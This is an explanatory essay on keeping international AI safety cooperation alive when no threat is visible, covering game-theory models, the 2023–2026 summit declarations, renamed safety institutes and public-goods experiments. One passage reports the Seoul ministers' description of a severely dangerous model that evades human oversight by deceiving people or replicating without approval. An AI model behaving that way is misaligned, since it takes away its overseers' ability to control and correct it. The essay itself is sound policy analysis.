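# Sustaining international cooperation on AI safety when no threat is visible

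## The problem of cooperating without a visible threat

International cooperation on AI safety includes the declarations, institutes, talks and treaties through which governments try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These dangers include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, and a loss of human control over AI systems. Governments have two main reasons to cooperate. The harms cross borders, and competition between states could push each of them to neglect safety, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals. The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 alarmed and excited governments enough to start a wave of such efforts. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a quiet period, when governments see no pressing sign of the danger an agreement addresses, whether or not the danger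 exists.

Public health offers a well-documented case. In 2003 SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, spread between countries, and the shock led members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to quickly revise the International Health Regulations, the rules on how states detect and report outbreaks. The 2005 revision was legally binding, and all 194 member states accepted it. Ijaz, Kasowski and colleagues (2012), in *International Health Regulations*, described this as an unusual episode of consensus. Each state promised to build "core capacities" such as laboratories, trained staff and data systems by June 2012.

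SARS did not return, and after the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic passed, parliaments criticised their governments for overreacting to it. Laboratories and staff still cost money every year. Only 42 states reported compliance at the 2012 deadline, and 64 by 2014, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. Of the 193 states that owed a report, another 81 asked for more time and 48 did not answer, according to *Toward a Common Secure Future*. States graded themselves, so even 64 may be too high. Sierra Leone had not complied when Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, and its missing capacities helped the disease spread quickly.

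A commitment on AI safety carries running costs of this kind, and it also slows companies down. When a government makes its companies test, report or wait, they lose time to companies in any rival country that doesn't.

### Three kinds of quiet

When no threat is visible, the danger may have gone or may be undetected. Once smallpox no longer circulated, countries could stop vaccinating the public, and continuing would have wasted money. In the years before Ebola, Sierra Leone faced a danger that nobody could see.

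Sometimes an agreement looks unnecessary because it prevented the harm. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox in *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), an essay on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit they give it afterwards. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, which gets little credit for the skin cancers it prevented. He adds that such a success can erode trust and make it harder to act in the next emergency.

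Officials in all these situations see a year in which nothing went wrong. The situations differ in what would happen if the agreement lapsed, and the only direct test is to let it lapse. Indirect evidence builds up slowly. Suppose officials think it equally likely that a danger has gone and that it persists unseen, and suppose an unseen danger would cause a visible incident in one year out of twenty. One quiet year lowers their estimate of the probability that the danger persists from 50 percent to about 49 percent, and ten in a row lower it to about 37 percent. If the agreement is preventing all incidents, a quiet year gives officials no information about whether it is needed, because the year would have been just as quiet if the danger had gone. This does not mean governments should keep every commitment forever, since they would then go on spending money on dangers that had disappeared.

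AI is a hard case because its capabilities can grow without any public incident. A developer can train a much stronger model inside a data centre, and outsiders may learn nothing until its release. Governments could test models instead of waiting for accidents, but the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing a prompt's wording can shift the results considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every way a system might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests for the government, has said that they cannot certify a system as safe. Governments can also dispute a worrying result. A model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice build a weapon, so a government that would rather not worry can plausibly argue for ignoring the score.

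Research capacity can grow even while everyone keeps an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause development with one six months behind the other. The gap between their models stays fixed, so officials watching it would see no change, but both countries keep installing chips. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it restarted two years in. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for real countries, but the effect requires only that research capacity keeps growing.

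Training the largest models takes large numbers of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think outsiders can detect and measure computing power. Governments may therefore be able to tell whether someone has the computing power to build a dangerous system, even when they cannot judge the system itself. This measure becomes less useful over time, because better algorithms need less computing power to produce the same model.

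### The prisoner's dilemma between two states

Suppose two leading states agree to hold back, and each can either comply or secretly advance. A state gets C if both comply, T if it alone breaks the agreement and the other does not respond, R if both race, and S if it alone complies.

| | State B complies | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State A complies** | A gets C, B gets C | A gets S, B gets T |
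| **State A advances** | A gets T, B gets S | A gets R, B gets R |

The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if both states rank the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: advancing alone (T), a shared pause (C), a race (R), and pausing while the other advances (S).

Gan builds the four payoffs from parts, which makes it easier to see where the ranking comes from. In his example survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one of them advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times what the state then holds, minus its cost:

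- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If state B complies, state A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by complying. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by complying. A does better by advancing whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both advance and get 1.0 each, when they would have got 2.5 each if both had complied with the pause. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or misunderstands the danger. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't help, because it doesn't change any of these numbers.

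The result depends on two conditions. The states play only once, so a breach brings no penalty in later dealings. They also cannot observe each other, so the compliant state cannot respond to a breakout, a secret advance meant to win a lead before others can react. If that state discovered the breakout in time and restarted its own programme, the cheat would get R instead of T. This possibility explains the interest in monitoring, the gathering of evidence on whether parties comply.

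The ranking also depends on how much danger governments perceive. With the rest of Gan's numbers unchanged, T falls below C if both governments believe a lone breakout carries more than a 34 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that expects the other to comply then no longer gains by cheating. A vivid alarm could have this effect for a while. As the alarm fades and the estimate drops back towards 20 percent, the temptation to cheat returns, even though the agreement is the same.

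How well the model fits AI is debatable. Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control. The size of T also depends on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In his scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only reaching that milestone first matters, the follower gains much less than T suggests, and the dilemma is milder.

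### What states sign, and what breaking it means

Governments can cooperate through several kinds of instrument, and a breach looks different in each. The least binding is the political declaration, which leaders endorse but which has no legal force. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. A state breaks a declaration by acting against it or by no longer mentioning the subject, and other states have no legal remedy. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that the word "safety" did not appear in the 2025 statement on AI from the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a code of conduct with many measures against risk.

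Governments can also link technical institutes, the public bodies that test AI models and develop testing methods. The United States announced an international network of them in late 2024. Members of such a network mainly share work rather than take on duties to each other, so a government defects by cutting its institute's budget, keeping its experts at home or giving the institute a different job. Outsiders may disagree about whether it has defected. For example, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Kraus notes that one could argue little had changed except the brand. But the institute also announced that it would not focus on bias, a subject it had earlier pledged to study.

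A communication channel is narrower. It commits two governments to talk, usually when something has gone wrong. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. A channel would be useful if AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, because the first government would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

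Breaking such a commitment means failing to answer, or answering falsely. Whether that counts as a breach depends on the wording. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. Without a definition, a government that stays silent can claim nothing reportable occurred. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in mid-November, and China's account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

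A state that ratifies a binding treaty and then breaks it violates international law, and the other parties may have grounds to suspend their own obligations in return. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. The United States was among the first to sign, after seeking exemptions for private companies. Scholefield and colleagues propose a stricter treaty, under which developers who train models above a set amount of computing power would face compulsory audits, and a network of institutes could order them to pause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, was quoted in The Straits Times calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Legal force would not guarantee compliance anyway, since two-thirds of states missed their targets under the health regulations, which were legally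 binding.

### Exit and neglect

Defection means breaking or quietly abandoning a commitment while others keep it. A state can defect openly by announcing its formal exit, and its duty then ends on a known date, often after a notice period. Kraus lists agreements and bodies that the first Trump administration left or moved to leave, including the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the World Health Organization. Exit can do great damage, but the remaining parties know that the state has left and can decide how to respond.

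A state neglects an agreement when it remains a party but stops doing the work. It makes no announcement, so it faces little diplomatic backlash, and few people are checking in a quiet period. The 48 governments that did not answer the WHO were still parties to the health regulations. Neglect is dangerous because a compliant state may believe it is getting the payoff C when it is getting S.

Neglect is also hard to interpret. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* attributes the shortfalls to competing priorities, weak public health systems, limited international support and poor oversight. The states involved mostly lacked resources or attention, and they were not competing with a rival. Competitors in an AI agreement would interpret each other's lapses less charitably. A rival might miss a report because its ministry is understaffed or because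 it is hiding a training run, and the state waiting for the report would have to decide which to believe.

Some commitments expire even though the parties have neither withdrawn from them nor neglected them. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies signed a pledge to limit the risks AI poses to elections, and many of them published progress reports. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort at the 2025 conference to replace it.

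## How AI safety commitments loosened between 2023 and early 2026

Governments made most of their early joint promises on AI safety at summits in Bletchley Park, England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each summit ended with at least one political declaration. The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and the passages on catastrophic risk disappeared.

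### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India but not Russia, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned the difficulty of keeping such systems under control. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, write risk-based policies at home and meet again in 2024 (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

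Outsiders could check very little of this. Governments encouraged AI developers to be open about how they would measure and control dangerous capabilities, but did not require it. Governments could each classify risks according to their own circumstances, and they gave nobody the job of checking whether promises were kept.

Two side agreements at Bletchley had longer-lasting effects. Ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies issued a separate statement on testing models (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023), which China did not join. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that governments also agreed to support a "state of the science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). This became the International AI Safety Report.

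The Seoul summit produced the most specific language on severe risk. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers said a model could be severely dangerous if it could give non-state groups meaningful help in acquiring chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without their approval.

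The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Such thresholds would be useful in a quiet period because testing could show that a model had crossed one before anyone was hurt. But the ministers did not require anyone to act when a model crossed a threshold, and they described the proposals only as an ambition. The New Delhi declaration, 21 months later, contains no thresholds. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), so the most detailed text on catastrophic risk lacked the support of one of the two leading AI states.

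Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made parallel promises in Seoul. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

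Anybody could see whether a company had published a framework, as at least twelve developers have now done, but it was harder to tell whether the company followed it. Each company set its own thresholds, judged its own models, and could change its approach later as long as it explained the change publicly.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The Law Gazette reported that sixty national governments, the EU and the African Union signed the final statement. China signed this time, but the United States and Britain, which had endorsed the main texts at Bletchley and Seoul, refused. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) summarises the Paris statement as a call for safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI.

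The two refusals seem to have had opposite motives. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the text for the government to disagree with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests more generously that Britain may have been defending the approach it began at Bletchley.

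The United States gave no reasons. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance argued against overly precautionary regulation, and Kraus quotes him criticising "hand-wringing about safety".

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The United States and Britain endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, as did China and Russia. India counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations on 21 February 2026, and 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined (Construction World, *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*, 2026).

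The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the version of the declaration with 89 endorsers, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Most of the text concerns access to AI, skills, science and energy use. In the passage closest to Bletchley's concerns, the participants call for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" and recognise the importance of voluntary measures led by industry.

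| Text | Endorsed by | Treatment of severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and lists cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China | Describes two severely dangerous capabilities and plans thresholds for them |
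| Paris statement, February 2025 | 60 countries, the EU and the African Union, including China but not the United States or Britain | Calls for AI that is safe, ethical, open and inclusive; Britain found it too weak on national security |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and organisations, later 91, including the United States, Britain and China | Mentions neither safety nor risk; notes "potential security aspects" |

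The verbs in the summit texts also weakened. At Bletchley governments "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, and in Seoul ministers "plan" to identify thresholds. In New Delhi the participants mostly "take note of" platforms and guides that others may choose to use. None of these texts required governments to report on their progress or accept inspection, and in New Delhi there was little to inspect because the endorsers had taken on no specific task concerning dangerous models.

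A declaration is only a rough guide to what governments do, because diplomats word it to suit every government involved. A ministry can keep testing models for biological risks after declarations stop mentioning those risks. The institutes that do this testing provide better evidence of government activity.

### New names and missions for the institutes

In early 2023 Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States launched its own institute that November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met on 21 November 2024, in San Francisco. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India were not members. Donald Trump had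 won the American presidential election two weeks before the meeting, and New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) already questioned whether his administration would keep such institutes in its strategy.

All three of these bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names within about 13 months. The first was Britain's, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

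Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These claims are plausible for weapons and cyberattacks, since governments had emphasised both at Bletchley. But the announcement did not mention loss of control over AI systems, which had also been a concern there.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security and said innovators would no longer face such limits. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would still test models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare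 American systems with those of adversaries, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international AI standards.

Some observers, including MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the US AI Safety Institute had kept its core mission under a new name. But Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, thought the government was replacing long-term risk reduction and public accountability with innovation, speed and competitiveness.

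The list of tasks supports parts of both views. The technical testing survived, but an institute that had joined a cooperative network now also had orders to resist other countries' rules. Lutnick's department also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it gives low priority to dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, which may be the ones that matter when no threat is visible.

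In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Members would concentrate on how to test AI systems well. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that shared methods would build trust and "support confident adoption", which is as much a commercial aim as a protective one. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test, so the narrower mission may have helped keep the network together.

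### Why the commitments loosened

Complacency is an obvious explanation for the change between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but the absence of an AI catastrophe cannot explain it alone, because none had occurred before either summit. The alarm of 2023 came from the novelty of the technology. Kraus recalls that within about six months of ChatGPT's release, a prominent open letter had called for a pause on training stronger systems and the head of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, was warning of human extinction.

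People then got used to AI, and many found it useful. Kraus cites Ipsos polling in which optimism about the net benefits of AI products rose by 10 percent in France and Germany and by 4 percent in the United States between 2022 and 2024. Meanwhile, technical evidence of danger was growing. In 2025 Anthropic, an American AI developer, strengthened its safeguards over concerns about AI-enabled biological threats, but the G7 statement on AI that summer did not mention biological threats.

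Changes of government explain much of the American record. The United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and helped create the institutes' network under Joe Biden, then refused to sign the Paris text and gave its own institute a different job under Trump. Part of the hostility was to the word "safety", which, according to Kraus, some Republicans believed was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. That belief would account for Lutnick's reference to censorship.

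France does not fit this explanation, because it changed course before Trump's election. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Britain also changed government in July 2024, but the new government's stated complaint in Paris was that the text did too little on security.

Commercial rivalry explains the French case better. The French AI company Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had record losses. A few weeks later in Paris, Vance warned other countries that partnering with cheap suppliers from authoritarian states meant "chaining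 your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported.

Governments outside the United States and China had their own reason to hurry, the fear that caution would leave them further behind. By one estimate that Kraus cites, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent. In prisoner's dilemma terms, commercial success raised T (the payoff from advancing alone), and the fear of falling behind made S (the payoff from complying alone) look worse.

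Companies that had made commitments in Seoul came under the same pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under the new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The summits also grew to include many more countries, most of which had no frontier developer to regulate and wanted access to the technology. This probably shaped the New Delhi text, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all signed the Seoul statement on severe risks, so a varied group of countries could agree on such language. The G7's statements also lost their emphasis on risk between 2023 and 2025, although its membership did not change.

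Rivalry accounts for the most cases, since it was a factor in France before Trump's election and in the United States after it. The absence of a disaster made it easier for governments to give in to that pressure, because none had to explain to its public why it was relaxing after one. Four summits are too few to separate these causes with much confidence, particularly as each had a different host that could shape the agenda to suit itself.

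### Was it a retreat?

Some participants saw the later summits as an expansion of the earlier ones. The Week wrote that India "widened the lens" from frontier risks to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the Paris text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. The older documents offer some support for this view. At Bletchley, governments had promised to bring in more countries and help developing ones build AI capacity, and in Seoul they treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

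The wider agenda also brought diplomatic gains. China signed in Paris and New Delhi after staying out of the Seoul agreement, and the United States rejoined the signatories in New Delhi. A government that joins a forum to get computing resources and training will already be taking part if the discussion returns to the dangers of AI.

The declarations retreated on catastrophic risk even as the forum grew. Governments added new topics, but they also dropped old promises. The New Delhi declaration does not repeat the warning from Bletchley or take up the thresholds from Seoul. Its long list of endorsers is also weak evidence of commitment, because a government could sign without slowing down a company or spending anything on safety.

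Technical cooperation held up better. In August 2025 Kraus found several institutes still jointly testing for AI threats. Britain and Canada had signed a memorandum between their institutes, and Britain and China had held their first dialogue on AI. Early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contained what RUSI called promising advances in managing frontier risks.

The International AI Safety Report continued as well. It summarises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI so that governments can argue from the same evidence. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further editions. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says the report is meant to keep policymakers' understanding current as capabilities increase. A recurring report can do this even in years without an incident,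 when officials would otherwise have little reason to return to the subject.

Kraus thought these efforts were increasingly the exception. They produce and share knowledge but do not oblige governments to act on worrying results. He also noted that AI had no established equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and no reliable technology for verifying that the leading AI states were keeping their promises.

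## How willingness to pay falls as danger seems less likely

Governments pay for safety now to avoid a loss that may never come, so their willingness to pay should depend on how likely they think the loss is. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested this by dividing students into 30 groups of six and giving each student €40. Over ten rounds, players could each put €0, €2 or €4 per round into their group's shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the group's members kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they faced a chance of losing all of it, which was 90 percent for ten groups, 50 percent for another ten and 10 percent for the rest. Players knew the odds from the start.

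An equal share of the target was €20, so a player who gave that much in a group that reached the target kept €20. A player who gave nothing in a group that missed the target still had €40, but would keep it only if the loss did not strike. On average, that player could expect to keep €4, €20 or €36, depending on whether the chance of loss was 90%, 50% or 10%.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Gives €20, group succeeds | Gives nothing, group fails (average) | Groups that reached the target |
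|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Even with a 90 percent chance of loss, half the groups missed the target, though only narrowly. Each player did best if the others covered the shortfall. Players who gave €20 in a group that failed anyway did worst, keeping an average of €2.

The low-risk groups responded sensibly to odds they knew to be correct, so it would be wrong to blame them for selfishness. At 10 percent, six players who reached the target would have paid €120 to avoid an average loss of €24. At 50 percent, the cost and the average loss were both €120. The target was clearly worth reaching only at 90 percent, where the group would otherwise lose €216 on average. A government in a quiet period has to guess the odds. If it guesses 10 percent when the truth is 90, the same reasoning leads it to stop paying for protection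 it needs.

Whether protection is worth paying for depends on its price as well as the odds of loss. A player whose contribution decides the outcome gains by paying when the chance of loss is higher than the share of their money they must give up, which was half in this experiment. If the target had required only €4 from each player, paying would have made sense at any risk above 10 percent. If ten quiet years lowered officials' estimate of the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 37 percent, a commitment that sacrifices 40 percent of what is at stake would no longer be worth keeping, but one that sacrifices 5 percent still would be.

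### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew that €120 would keep them safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know how much is enough. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding.

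Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Another ten knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. A third set of ten knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The last ten groups knew neither. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

Eight of the ten groups with full information avoided the loss, as did all ten groups that were unsure only of its size. None of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold avoided it. Sixteen of them contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance.

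Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation because the average loss was still €15 and a group that fell short was still certain to lose something. This is consistent with Milinski's results, because a lower probability of loss reduces the average loss.

An unknown threshold changes what each chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 135 chips, the last player can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. If the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group needs 200 chips to be safe, and each chip above 100 reduces the chance of loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the usual €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The chip costs the buyer €1, although the ten players together gain €2 from it.

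Each player therefore prefers to stop after ten cheap chips. If everyone stops there, the group has 100 chips and no chance of avoiding the loss. Even a cheap chip then costs its buyer more than it returns, so purely self-interested players would end up giving nothing. The students gave more than that, but the groups with an unknown threshold still averaged only about 77 to 80 chips, compared with more than 150 in the other groups.

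From their proposals and pledges alone, the groups that went on to fail would have seemed more committed than the others. Players facing an unknown threshold proposed higher targets, about 167 chips against 150, and pledged slightly more, about 16 chips each, but then gave only about eight. Between 75 and 82 percent of them gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent of players with a known threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged. Players told the researchers that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

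Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of W chips, each chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/W, a benefit of 15/W euros. A chip is worth buying if 15/W is at least 0.95, so W can be at most 15.8. They tested this limit with ranges narrower and wider than 15.8 chips, all centred on 150.

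| Possible threshold | Width of range | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. When the range was only ten chips wider, no group escaped. The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 and seem to come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three conditions between them. Each condition had only ten groups, but cooperation broke down where the formula predicted.

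### An unknown threshold for dangerous AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could cause a catastrophe. A government that makes its companies wait another three months reduces the danger by some small, unknown amount, and its own country bears the full cost of the delay. It is in much the same position as a player deciding whether to buy another €1 chip. The summits produced no agreed thresholds for severe risk, though AI developers have published their own. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the developers' thresholds differ substantially, and nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

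Governments know less than the students did. The students knew the range in which the threshold lay and that every value in it was equally likely. Governments have no agreed range, and the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls as algorithms improve. The students also found out immediately whether they had crossed the threshold, while a government might not find out for months. A student who kept chips back only saved money, whereas a state that breaks an AI agreement may also gain power over its rivals.

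A larger possible loss could make cooperation easier. By the formula above, players who stood to lose €95 instead of €15 would have had reason to cooperate even when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. The losses from an AI catastrophe might be far greater than what governments would give up through restraint, so governments that took the possibility seriously could cooperate despite a lot of uncertainty about where the danger begins.

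But they would have to keep taking the danger seriously. If the players had believed that crossing the threshold had only a 50 percent chance of costing them €15, the widest range they could tolerate would have fallen from 15.8 chips to 7.9, so the 10-chip range from 145 to 155 would have been too wide. A long quiet period can have the same effect on governments, because they come to think a disaster less likely without learning more about where the threshold lies.

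Negotiators could choose a threshold themselves, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, but they would need penalties to enforce it, even though everyone would know the number. When people know exactly where a natural threshold lies, the fear of crossing it deters them without enforcement. The groups with an unknown threshold also proposed targets, but players who ignored them suffered no penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol as a penalty that worked.

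Better tests of AI models could narrow the uncertainty, but governments might see little benefit for a long time. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group, although more players kept their pledges. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. The warnings in the Bletchley and Seoul texts may therefore have been useful even without numbers.

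Laboratory experiments cannot show how far states would follow this pattern. The players were students in Magdeburg who risked a few euros provided by the researchers, decided alone and had equal resources. Governments decide through ministries and parliaments and deal with the same rivals for decades, and two of them are far ahead of the rest in AI. There is little reason to expect an agreement between states to fail at the same level of uncertainty as the student groups did.

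The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because the reasoning behind it applies to anyone who bears the full cost of a shared benefit. The climate talks are weak evidence for this. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments recognised a 2°C limit on global warming, then pledged cuts so small that Barrett and Dannenberg thought they would almost certainly miss it. But the many other obstacles to climate policy could also explain the small pledges.

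### What voters reward

Elected governments also have to consider what voters will reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,100 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. They also controlled for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood at each election.

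Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at an estimated cost of about $27,000 in relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

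The $15 estimate depends on assumptions about interest rates and how quickly flood defences and similar projects wear out. It is also an average for the projects the government chose to fund. If officials funded the most urgent ones first, the next project on the list would prevent less damage, though it could prevent far less and still be worth the money.

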